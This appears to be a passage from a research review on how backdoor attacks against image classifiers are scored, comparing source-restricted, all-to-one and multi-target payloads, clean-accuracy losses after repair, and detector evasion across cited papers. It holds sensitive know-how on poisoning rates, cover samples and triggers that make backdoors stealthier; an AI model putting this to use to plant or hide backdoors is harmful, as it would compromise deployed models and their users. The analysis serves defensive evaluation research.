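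The restricted attacks use CIFAR10-DVS, a set of motion-sensitive camera recordings of CIFAR-10 pictures moving across a screen. It has 1,000 recordings in each of ten classes, and *Efficient Processing of Spatio-Temporal Data Streams With Spiking Neural Networks* describes a split that keeps a tenth of each class for testing. The percentages in *T-Backdoor* are consistent with test classes of 100 recordings. For example, 49.67% is 149 out of 300, the total for three such classes.

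| Trigger | Clean, all classes | Clean, three source classes | Clean, other seven (calculated) | Source ASR | FTR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latency | 67.1% | 49.67% | 74.6% | 83.67% | 28.00% |
| Rate | 68.2% | 54.00% | 74.3% | 79.00% | 41.33% |
| Jitter | 67.4% | 51.67% | 74.1% | 80.67% | 26.83% |

The fourth column is calculated from the two before it. For latency, the value is (10 × 67.1 − 3 × 49.67) ÷ 7 = 74.6. The model recognises only half of the clean source recordings but three quarters of the others, a gap of 24.9 points. Sampling error on the source figure is about three points, which is too small to explain the gap.

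The attack may not explain the whole gap either. *T-Backdoor* gives the clean network's accuracy over all classes, 71.00%, but not on the source classes (1, 2 and 3). Without that baseline, readers can't tell how much of the gap existed before the attack, though the overall figures narrow the range. The latency model gets 39 fewer of the 1,000 test recordings right than the clean network does. If accuracy on the other seven classes did not change, accuracy on the source classes fell by 13 percentage points, and nearly half of the gap existed before the attack. If the attack caused the whole gap, the clean network was 71% accurate on both groups, and the attack lowered accuracy on the source classes by 21.3 points and raised it on the other seven by 3.6.

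Equal accuracy is unlikely, because these classes differ in difficulty. In the usual CIFAR-10 numbering, given in *PDR-CapsNet* (2023), the target, class 0, is airplane, and classes 1 to 3 are automobile, bird and cat. Cats and birds were the two hardest classes for the networks in *Contraction Properties of the Global Workspace Primitive* (2023), which had no backdoors. *Cumulative-Goodness Free-Riding in Forward-Forward Networks* (2026) reports that another ordinary CIFAR-10 network was 95.6% accurate on automobiles, 88.2% on birds and 78.7% on cats. Its accuracy averaged 87.5% on these three classes and 92.8% on the other seven.

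That network therefore makes 1.7 times as many errors on these three classes as on the rest. If the clean spiking network had the same ratio, its accuracy on the source classes would have been about 59%, and the latency attack would have lowered it by about nine points. This is a rough guess, since still photographs and filmed ones may not be hard to classify in the same way, but it suggests much of the 24.9-point gap comes from the choice of source classes.

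On the same dataset, the paper's all-to-one backdoors had an overall clean accuracy of 67.7% with the latency trigger, 71.2% with rate and 71.4% with jitter. The restricted versions scored 0.6, 3.0 and 4.0 points lower, respectively. This fits the idea that a restricted rule is harder to learn, but each figure has a sampling error of about 1.5 points, and the comparison doesn't show which classes lost accuracy.

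*T-Backdoor* also doesn't report which labels the misclassified source recordings receive. If all of the latency model's errors on clean source recordings were to the target label, half of the source recordings would get that label without any trigger, and the trigger would raise the rate by only 33 points, to 83.67%. If the errors were spread evenly over the nine wrong labels, only 5.6% would get the target label without the trigger. The share of clean source inputs classified as the target is a more specific sign of a backdoor than a loss of accuracy. In *Contraction Properties of the Global Workspace Primitive*, ordinary networks mostly confused animals with other animals and vehicles with other vehicles, so a clean model should not label many cats as airplanes.

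Clean accuracy also affects how to read the FTR column. *T-Backdoor* doesn't define FTR, but it appears to exclude the target class. The rates of 41.33% and 26.83% correspond to 248 and 161 out of 600 recordings, which is six classes, and no whole number out of 700 gives either rate. It is unclear whether FTR counts every wrong answer or only recordings classified as the target. If it counts every wrong answer, the latency trigger may have caused very little of its 28.00% FTR, since the model already misclassifies 25.4% of clean recordings from the seven non-source classes.

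### Class losses after repair

The most thorough evidence on averages comes from models that someone has tried to repair. Song, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Backdoor Repair Evaluation*, compare the clean accuracy of each class before and after a repair. They define the preservation loss of class c as

D(c) = max(0, accuracy on c before repair − accuracy on c after repair).

A class that improves is given a loss of zero, so it can't cancel a loss elsewhere. The losses are summarized in two ways. Worst-class loss is the largest D(c), and tail loss is the average over the most affected classes, which Song and colleagues set at a fifth of the total (two classes out of ten, or 20 out of 100). Where a fifth isn't a whole number, as with the 8.6 classes of GTSRB, the last class counts in part. If only one class loses accuracy in a ten-class model, by 30 points, and four classes in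 another lose 30, 28, 26 and 24 points, worst-class loss is 30 for both models, but tail loss is 15 for the first and 29 for the second.

Song and colleagues tested six repair methods against three attacks on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and GTSRB. Each method had three attempts and used 5% of the training data, known to be clean. From every attempt, they chose the repaired model with the highest overall clean accuracy among those with an ASR of at most 10% on non-target images. They examined accuracy losses by class only afterwards, so these losses occurred in models that would have ranked best in an ordinary evaluation.

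The leading example used the Input-Aware attack, which makes a different trigger for each image, and the D3 repair, which retrains the network while pushing its parameters away from their backdoored values. On CIFAR-100, D3 cut ASR from 86.25% to 0.05% and raised overall clean accuracy by 0.72 points. Yet the worst class lost between 24 and 26 points in each of the three attempts. The tail loss was 11.13 points, so the 20 worst classes alone would have lowered overall accuracy by 2.2 points. For overall accuracy to rise by 0.72 points, the other 80 classes must have gained an average of about 3.7 points.

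The next table lists this case and five others. BadNet is the small-square attack of Gu and colleagues, and WaNet's trigger is a slight warping of the image. Of the defenses, ANP switches off neurons that react strongly to small disturbances, and I-BAU trains the network to resist patterns that mislead it.

| Dataset, attack and repair | ASR after repair | Change in overall accuracy | Tail loss | Worst-class loss |
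|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, Input-Aware, D3 | 0.05% | +0.72 | 11.13 | 25.00 |
| CIFAR-100, BadNet, ANP | 5.73% | −1.91 | 12.43 | 52.00 |
| CIFAR-100, WaNet, ANP | 2.27% | +2.20 | 4.32 | 16.67 |
| GTSRB, Input-Aware, I-BAU | 0.85% | +0.69 | 6.60 | 25.19 |
| CIFAR-10, BadNet, ANP | 5.07% | −1.20 | 8.78 | 15.53 |
| CIFAR-10, WaNet, ordinary retraining | 9.83% | +0.93 | 0.55 | 0.75 |

The last row shows that a repair need not harm any class much. In the other rows, the change in overall accuracy barely indicates how much the worst-hit class lost. In the second row, the attacker's target class lost 52 points, the largest loss in the main experiments, but this contributed only about half a point to the fall in overall accuracy.

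In 36 of the 48 combinations of dataset, attack and repair method, the target was not the worst class in any attempt. On CIFAR-10, however, it was the worst in 17 of 46 attempts (37%), compared with about 10% expected by chance. Different repair methods also tended to harm different classes. Song and colleagues compared lists of the most affected classes for each pair of methods, dividing the number of classes on both lists by the number on at least one. The median was 0.22, compared with a little over 0.1 expected for two random lists. Evaluators therefore can't identify the vulnerable classes beforehand and test only those.

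An average that gives every class equal weight can still hide losses in individual classes. Song and colleagues tried this weighting on GTSRB, whose classes differ in size, and it changed the overall result by only 0.46 points on average. The average stayed level or rose in 14 of 16 cases, yet tail loss was above zero in all 16. The tail loss result is weak evidence by itself, because D(c) is never negative and random variation alone would produce some tail loss. The large losses are better evidence, and they also appeared on CIFAR-100 with other target classes and network designs.

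Some of the smaller worst-class losses may also be noise. Suppose a repair changes whether the model is right on 20 of the 100 test images in each CIFAR-100 class, at random in either direction. Each class's accuracy would then typically move by about 4.5 points, and the worst of the 100 classes would lose about 11, even if the repair did no real harm. Repeating the repair doesn't remove this effect if the test images stay the same. Noise could explain the losses of nine or ten points that Song and colleagues found in some cases, but it is unlikely to explain a loss of 25 points and certainly can't explain one of 52.

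The study started from a model that already had a backdoor, and all its main attacks were all-to-one. It gives strong evidence that an average can hide large losses in single classes, but no evidence about whether source-restricted attacks cause such losses.

### Which classes to report, and against which baseline

For a source-restricted backdoor, clean accuracy should be reported separately for each source class, the target class and whichever class lost the most accuracy. The attack is most likely to harm the source and target classes, and including the class with the largest loss catches unexpected damage elsewhere. With several source classes, a pooled figure such as the 49.67% in *T-Backdoor* can hide one badly damaged class among three, just as an overall figure can. The share of clean source images classified as the target should also be reported. *Understanding Backdoor Vulnerabilities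 in Vertical Federated Learning* (Zhao, Lu and colleagues, 2026) also recommends analysis by class because averages can mask differences, although its own class-by-class results are for attack success, not clean accuracy.

The harm done by an attack should be measured against a network of the same design, trained in the same way on the same data but without the poisoned images and cover samples. Song and colleagues' formula can then be used by substituting the clean network for the model before repair and the backdoored network for the repaired one. Each class's accuracy in the backdoored network has to be compared with the same class's accuracy in the clean network. This matters for experiments like Wang and colleagues', which pick a new source class for each of six runs, because differences in difficulty between classes may affect accuracy more than the attack does.

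A study of repair needs to compare the repaired network with both the clean network and the backdoored one. Suppose the clean network recognises 90% of source images, the backdoored one 60%, and the repaired one also 60%. Song and colleagues' preservation loss for this class is zero because the repair did not lower accuracy, but the repaired network's accuracy is still 30 points below the clean network's.

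Comparing a backdoored network with a single clean one may not be enough to show that the backdoor lowered accuracy on a class. *Cumulative-Goodness Free-Riding in Forward-Forward Networks* compares seven variants of a network, all trained without an attack. Their overall accuracies lie within 0.41 points of each other, but their accuracies on cats range from 74.5% to 80.2%. A five-point drop on cats between one clean and one backdoored network could therefore come from ordinary differences in training. Training several of each would show how much accuracy on a class varies between training runs.

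The main drawback of reporting by class is that each estimate rests on fewer images. At an accuracy of 70%, the sampling error is about 1.4 percentage points with 1,000 test images, 4.6 with 100 and 14 with ten. Even with many images, a large relative change can be tiny in absolute terms. In Gu and colleagues' all-to-all attack on handwritten digits, the clean error on the digit 4 doubled from 0.20% to 0.40%, or two more images. *ConFoc* used only ten GTSRB test images per class in one experiment. The total of 430 is enough for a fair estimate of overall accuracy, but a 20-point loss in one class would be two images.

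Worst-class loss needs the most caution because noise inflates it, as it does the highest FTR of any class. Noise inflates tail loss less, since tail loss averages over several classes. The source and target classes largely avoid this bias if the attacker chose them before anyone measured their accuracy. Even a small test set then gives an unbiased, though imprecise, estimate of the backdoor's effect on their clean accuracy.

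## Can published results for different payloads be compared?

Some published results for different payloads can be compared, once a reader has checked which images the authors scored and what else differed between the experiments. A scoring rule made for all-to-one backdoors can rank two source-restricted attacks in the wrong order. But other differences between experiments can matter more than the scoring rule. For example, two published false trigger rates (FTRs) for the same kind of attack on GTSRB differ by more than ten points, and scoring explains at most about a fifth of that gap.

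### Two results for one kind of attack

Tang and colleagues report that the trigger in their TaCT attack caused 4.7% of images outside the source class to be misclassified. In *CASSOCK*, Wang and colleagues built their own version of such an attack as a baseline and measured 15.1%. Both experiments used one source class, cover samples and the GTSRB traffic signs, but they differed in many other ways.

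| | TaCT, with 1% cover images | *CASSOCK* baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Rate outside the source class | 4.7% | 15.1% |
| Source ASR | 98.0% | 93.44% |
| Clean accuracy | 96.5% | 95.63% |
| Mislabelled images | 2% of all training images, about 800 | 5% of the source class, about 46 |
| Cover images | 1% of all training images, about 400 | About 46 or about 1,870 |
| Classes that supply them | Probably two | Probably all 41 non-source classes |
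| Network | 8 layers | ResNet20, with 20 layers |
| Image size | 32 × 32 pixels | 48 × 48 pixels |
| Trigger | Not stated; a box in related tests | Small square in the bottom right corner |
| Class pairs | Not stated | Average over six random pairs |
| Images scored | Everything outside the source class | Non-source classes |
| What counts | "Misclassification", not defined further | Target hits only |

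The counts in the right-hand column assume a source class of average size (912 training images). The number of cover images is uncertain because *CASSOCK* describes the procedure in two ways. The two papers take percentages of different things, although Wang and colleagues call their 5% "aligned with" the earlier work. Tang and colleagues used about 17 times as many mislabelled images.

The metric differences in the last two rows can account for only part of the 10.4-point gap. TaCT's FTR is at most 4.8% (4.7 × 42 ÷ 41). This assumes that "misclassification" means any wrong answer, that every wrong answer was a target hit, and that the 42 classes outside the source include the target class, whose images add no errors. The *CASSOCK* figure is at least 13.0% ((42 × 15.1 − 100) ÷ 41). This assumes that the test included target images, contrary to the figure's definition, and that they kept their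 labels. The gap between these extremes is still 8.2 points. Other readings widen it. For example, if TaCT's 4.7% includes target images that kept their labels, its FTR is only 2.4%.

At least 8.2 points must therefore come from differences between the experiments. The number of cover images could account for much of this. Tang and colleagues measured 12.1% with about 40 cover images, so if the *CASSOCK* baseline used 46, a fairer comparison is 12.1% against 15.1%. If it used 1,870, the high FTR is harder to explain. The smaller number of mislabelled images can't explain the high FTR, since false triggering fell in both papers when fewer images were mislabelled.

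Detection results support the view that the two attacks differed in strength. Tang and colleagues' detector, SCAn, flags classes whose training images form two distinct groups. At a setting that caught 95% of the classes poisoned by TaCT on GTSRB, it wrongly flagged 0.15% of clean ones. Wang and colleagues report that SCAn detected 61% of the datasets poisoned by their baseline attack. Tang and colleagues estimate that SCAn needs about 50 attack images to work reliably when it processes images one at a time. An attack with 46 would be near that limit, although the two tests were not identical.

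The trigger may also matter. With the same shares of mislabelled and cover images on GTSRB, Tang and colleagues' source ASR ranged from 82.4% to 99.3% across four triggers. On CIFAR-10 it was 76% with code that put the trigger at a random position and 98% with code that always put it in the same place. Tang and colleagues do not give the FTR for each trigger, so the trigger's effect on the 15.1% is unknown. No one varied the network, the image size or the class pair on its own, so the rest of the gap cannot be divided among them.

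This affects how much credit the improved *CASSOCK* attack deserves. Its source ASR of 95.92% and FTR of 2.3% are both far better than its baseline's. Compared with TaCT's published results, its source ASR is two points lower, and its FTR is lower by either 2.4 points or almost nothing, depending on how Tang and colleagues calculated theirs. *CASSOCK* tested the baseline and the improved attack in the same way, so its results show that a fainter trigger on the poisoned images improves this baseline. They don't establish that the improved attack beats TaCT at its best, though it seems to need far fewer mislabelled images.

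### A 100% success rate with unknown scope

Researchers can avoid differences between laboratories by retraining the older attacks themselves. Cheng and colleagues did this for LOTUS, their attack that gives each part of the source class its own trigger. They retrained seven earlier attacks on CIFAR-10 in a setting they call label-specific, putting the trigger on images of class 0 and labelling them class 9. They then tried to remove each backdoor with several repair methods. The table shows the ASR for five of the eight attacks. LIRA learns a faint trigger for each image, and DFST changes the style of the whole image.

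| Attack | Before repair | After retraining on clean data | After ANP |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 100.00% | 1.74% | 0.32% |
| WaNet | 98.57% | 1.37% | 0.54% |
| LIRA | 100.00% | 2.19% | 37.91% |
| DFST | 99.97% | 22.86% | 36.17% |
| LOTUS | 93.80% | 46.90% | 34.90% |

LOTUS has the lowest ASR before repair, which Cheng and colleagues describe as a trade-off for its resistance to repair. But the comparison includes only clean accuracy and ASR, and the paper gives rates for triggered images of other classes only for LOTUS.

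Without those rates, readers cannot tell whether the 100% for BadNets comes from a trigger that works on every class. The description of the retrained attacks doesn't mention cover samples. When Tang and colleagues trained without them, their traffic-sign trigger also worked on about half of the images from other classes. LOTUS, by contrast, trains on triggered images of other classes with their correct labels, so it had to learn a harder rule. The table shows only the resulting loss in performance, not any reduction in false triggering.

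The missing rates could reverse the ranking. If the BadNets model had an FTR of 52%, as in the traffic-sign experiment, its source ASR would exceed its FTR by 48 points. For LOTUS on CIFAR-10, the difference is about 79 points, even if we accept its off-class rate of 14.37% as reported. This is only an illustration, because the 52% comes from another dataset and network, but the published comparison doesn't rule out such a rate for BadNets.

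Cheng and colleagues also trained a relaxed version of LOTUS, with a smaller penalty for responding to the wrong trigger. Its ASR rose to 98.20%, and after ANP it was 27.97% instead of 34.90%. Loosening the restriction on triggers thus removes most of the gap to the older attacks. The paper gives neither a wrong-trigger rate nor an off-class rate for this version, so it is unknown how much false triggering increased.

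The results after repair are easier to interpret because they measure how often each trigger still works on class 0, whether or not it also leaks into other classes. LOTUS did best by a wide margin after ordinary retraining. Cheng and colleagues write that it outperformed all the other attacks under every repair, but LIRA and DFST scored slightly higher after ANP.

Leaks also affect the detection tests less than one might expect. Cheng and colleagues gave each detector 100 clean images, all from class 0, and had it search for a trigger that moved them to another label. A leak in any other class therefore could not reveal an attack. If LOTUS escaped detection, it was probably because it uses several triggers, not because it is restricted to one class.

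### Leaving an attack out

*Long-Tailed Backdoor Attack Using Dynamic Data Augmentation Operations* (2026) studies all-to-one attacks on datasets in which some classes have many training images and others few. It leaves LOTUS out of its main comparison because LOTUS triggers work only on parts of one class, while an all-to-one trigger should work on images from every class. It concludes that the success rates "are not directly comparable under a unified evaluation protocol".

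This is right about the headline numbers. An ASR averaged over all non-target classes would make LOTUS look like a failure, and an ASR on one class would leave out most of what an all-to-one attack is supposed to do. But a partial comparison is possible, because the all-to-one models also have a success rate on LOTUS's source class. That rate and LOTUS's source ASR both measure how often the attack works on images from that class.

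The long-tailed paper provides some of the necessary data by reporting ASR separately for classes with many, a medium number of, and few training images. In one test of the Input-Aware attack on CIFAR-10, these rates were 89.15%, 79.64% and 64.06%, and the overall rate was 74.83%. Someone comparing this attack with a backdoor restricted to a rare class should use a figure near 64% rather than the overall rate.

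The split also reveals which images the authors scored. Suppose the three groups contain three, three and four classes, and the target belongs to the first. Without the target, the average is

(2 × 89.15 + 3 × 79.64 + 4 × 64.06) ÷ 9 = 74.83.

This matches the published figure exactly, and the same calculation works for targets in the other two groups. The overall rate is therefore a non-target ASR, although the experiment's description does not define it.

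### Attacks with several targets

*Enhancing All-to-X Backdoor Attacks with Optimized Target Class Mapping* (Wang, Tian et al., 2026) compares payloads directly. The tested attacks use one trigger and divide the classes into X groups, each with its own target. X = 1 is the all-to-one payload, and X = 10 is all-to-all on CIFAR-10. Every class is a source, so these attacks have no FTR.

The paper defines ASR as the proportion of poisoned samples "misclassified into the target classes". This could mean the target assigned to the image's own group (the stricter reading) or any of the X targets (the looser one). With ten targets, every label is a target, so the looser reading would count any wrong answer as a success. The results also fit the stricter reading better. ASR fell from 97.4% with one target to 89.2% with two, and sending images to the wrong one of the two targets would lower ASR only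 under the stricter reading.

For X = 1, the ASR calculation must have excluded images of the target class from both the numerator and the denominator. If correctly classified target images had counted as successes, they alone would have contributed about ten points, but one defence reduced ASR to 0.6%. If those images had counted only in the denominator, ASR could not have exceeded 90%, but it was 97.4%. With X = 10, all ten classes have an image label to change, so the set of scored classes probably differs slightly between payloads.

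| Number of targets | ASR with 5% poisoned images | ASR with 0.2% poisoned images |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97.4% | 87.8% |
| 5 | 87.6% | 50.7% |
| 10 | 86.7% | 43.8% |

The network, dataset and trigger stay the same in each column, so the payload is the likely cause of the decline. But the size of the decline depends heavily on the poisoning rate. Going from one target to ten lowers the result by 10.7 points when 5% of the images are poisoned and by 44 points when 0.2% are. If one paper tested all-to-one attacks at 5% and another tested all-to-all attacks at 0.2%, comparing their results would greatly exaggerate the effect of the payload.

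Part of the decline occurs because clean accuracy limits the success rate of an all-to-all backdoor. If that limit is 93.65% here, as it is for the similar network in BackdoorBench, the all-to-all attack is about seven points below it. The all-to-one attack is 2.6 points below its own limit of 100%. Measured against these limits, the difference between the two attacks would then be about four points instead of 10.7.

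The choice of classes also affects ASR, even when the payload stays the same. Wang and colleagues grouped similar classes and chose a target unlike any of them. On CIFAR-100 with ten targets, this raised ASR by an average of 25.8 points over a random assignment. In a source-restricted attack, the attacker similarly picks both the source and the target, so two papers that use different class pairs may report different rates for equally good methods.

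### What surveys and benchmarks hold constant

Abad and colleagues looked for such problems in 183 papers on backdoor defences from 2018 to 2025. They also ran more than 3,000 experiments and found that a defence's effectiveness varied substantially with the set-up. Over 73% of the defences were tested on MNIST or CIFAR-10, while only about 20% of the papers used ImageNet-1K, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes.

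The popularity of ten-class datasets matters because the number of classes affects comparisons between payloads. With one source class, a perfect source-restricted backdoor has a non-target ASR of 11.1% on CIFAR-10 and 0.1% on ImageNet-1K, whereas a perfect all-to-one backdoor scores 100% on both. Any comparison based on that rate would make the restricted attack appear far less effective on ImageNet-1K than on CIFAR-10.

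Abad and colleagues define ASR as the number of backdoor activations divided by the number of triggered inputs. For a source-restricted attack, the numerator is as unclear as the denominator, because a false trigger is also an activation. Their experiments used BadNets, Blended, WaNet, AdvDoor and Narcissus. Researchers normally run all five as all-to-one attacks, so these experiments provide little evidence of how well defences work against a restricted payload.

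For each of the 183 papers, Abad and colleagues recorded metrics in two groups, attack performance and stealth, and noted whether the paper measured clean performance. They had no separate group for firing on the wrong class. They published the whole dataset, including the attacks each defence was tested against, and about 80% of the papers come with source code. Other researchers could start from these to find defences tested on a restricted attack and compute the missing rates.

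The benchmark BackdoorBench gives researchers common code, datasets, networks and formulas, which removes many of the differences that make TaCT and the *CASSOCK* baseline hard to compare. This makes two all-to-one results more comparable. But its standard scores do not separate source from non-source images, so using it to compare an all-to-one result with a source-restricted one may only ensure that both have the same unsuitable denominator.

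### How large must a difference be?

Even with identical conventions, two rates may differ because each comes from a limited number of images. If the true rate is p and the test has n independent images, the standard error of the measured rate is

√(p × (1 − p) ÷ n).

About 95% of measurements fall within two standard errors of the true rate. For a rate of 95%, this gives:

| Source images tested | Standard error, in points | Range either way, in points |
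|---|---|---|
| 1,000 (one CIFAR-10 class) | 0.7 | 1.4 |
| 294 (average GTSRB class) | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| 100 (one CIFAR-100 class) | 2.2 | 4.3 |
| 60 | 2.8 | 5.5 |

A difference between two rates has a larger error than either rate alone. If two attacks each succeed on about 95% of separate sets of 1,000 images, their rates must differ by about two percentage points before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. With 100 images each, they must differ by about six. When both attacks are tested on the same images, counting the images where only one attack succeeds gives a more sensitive test, but this requires per-image results, which papers rarely publish.

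Cheng and colleagues report that LOTUS has a source ASR of 92.00% on CIFAR-100 with one network and 89.00% with another. The source class has 100 test images, so the difference is three images. LOTUS also divides the class into four parts of roughly equal size, which leaves about 25 images to test each trigger. Success on 23 of 25 images is compatible with a true rate from about 75% to 98%, so we can't tell from the paper's figures whether all four triggers work equally well on this dataset.

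The FTR has much less sampling error, because there are many non-source images. LOTUS's off-class rate of 11.23% on CIFAR-100 presumably comes from at least 9,800 images, which would give a standard error of about 0.3 points. The real uncertainty is larger if a few classes cause most of the false triggers, since another choice of source and target could give a very different average.

The formula also does not account for differences between training runs. Cheng and colleagues report their basic CIFAR-10 experiment, with the same network and four triggers, in several tables, with source ASRs between 91.40% and 94.30%. The thousand test images were presumably the same each time, so most of this spread must come from training. A lead of two or three points would therefore be weak evidence that one attack is better than another if each had been trained only once.

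Defences can greatly increase the variation. Wang and colleagues applied Fine-Pruning, which removes neurons that are inactive on clean images, to an existing type of attack with eight randomly assigned targets. Over five runs, the ASR averaged 47.1% with a standard deviation of 40.4 points, so the defence must have worked well in some runs and hardly at all in others. The standard error of that average is 18 points, regardless of how many images they tested.

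### Converting one rate into another

When two papers differ only in scoring, arithmetic can often fix the problem. Let K be the number of classes and S the number of source classes, all with equally many test images. Let A be the source ASR, F the FTR, and R the share of triggered target images that keep their label. Then

non-target ASR = (S × A + (K − 1 − S) × F) ÷ (K − 1)

all-input ASR = (S × A + (K − 1 − S) × F + R) ÷ K.

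If the classes differ in size, their shares of the test set replace these counts. Papers seldom report R, but assuming it is 100% introduces little error when there are many classes. With 43 classes, an error of ten percentage points in R changes the all-input ASR by 0.2 percentage points.

The next table applies the formulas to the published GTSRB results. TaCT appears twice because its FTR depends on whether the 4.7% includes target images.

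| Attack | Source ASR | FTR | Non-target ASR | All-input ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *CASSOCK* baseline | 93.4% | 15.1% | 17.0% | 18.9% |
| *CASSOCK* improved | 95.9% | 2.3% | 4.5% | 6.7% |
| TaCT, target images excluded | 98.0% | 4.7% | 6.9% | 9.1% |
| TaCT, target images included | 98.0% | 2.4% | 4.7% | 6.9% |

The improved *CASSOCK* attack is better than its baseline in the first two columns. In the last two, the baseline appears to be about three or four times as successful, but only because its trigger fires more often on the wrong classes. A benchmark that ranked these attacks by non-target ASR would place the baseline higher because of the fault that the improved attack was designed to remove.

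Working backwards is sometimes possible. A paper that reports source ASR and non-target ASR has given enough information to find the FTR:

F = ((K − 1) × non-target ASR − S × A) ÷ (K − 1 − S).

This calculation is reliable when there are few source classes, because small errors in the published rates stay small. Finding the source ASR from the other two rates is much less reliable. For the *CASSOCK* baseline, subtracting 41 × 15.1 from 42 × 17.0 gives 94.9%. But the published rates are rounded to one decimal place, so the true value could be anywhere from about 91% to 99%, and sampling error widens that range.

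A non-target ASR on its own is even less informative. In the ten-class example, a non-target ASR of 18.9% is consistent with any source ASR from 0% to 100%, with the FTR falling from 21.25% to 8.75% as the source ASR rises. Readers can't infer the missing source ASR from a paper's claim that the attack succeeded.

Other conversions require the triggered response table. An FTR that counts every wrong answer gives only an upper limit on the FTR that counts just target hits, and finding the exact value requires knowing how many of the wrong answers were the target class. An average FTR also doesn't determine the rate in the worst class. With 41 equally large non-source classes, an average of 2.3% could mean 2.3% in every class, or 94% in one class and 0% in the others. The table is also needed to separate classes that supplied cover samples from those that did not, or to convert a pooled source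 ASR into an average over source classes.

Even the full table doesn't give the ASR among images that the model classifies correctly without the trigger. Calculating it requires comparing each image's predictions with and without the trigger. For example, if the source ASR is 95% and clean accuracy on the source class is 90%, the ASR among correctly classified images could be anywhere from 94.4% to 100%.

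Scoring an all-to-one model on one class gives a source ASR that can be fairly compared with a restricted model's, and scoring it on the remaining classes gives an FTR, which will be high by design. But no conversion of existing results can show how well the same trigger would have worked if the attacker had tried to restrict it. Finding that out requires training a model with each payload, using the same trigger, network, class pair and number of mislabelled images.
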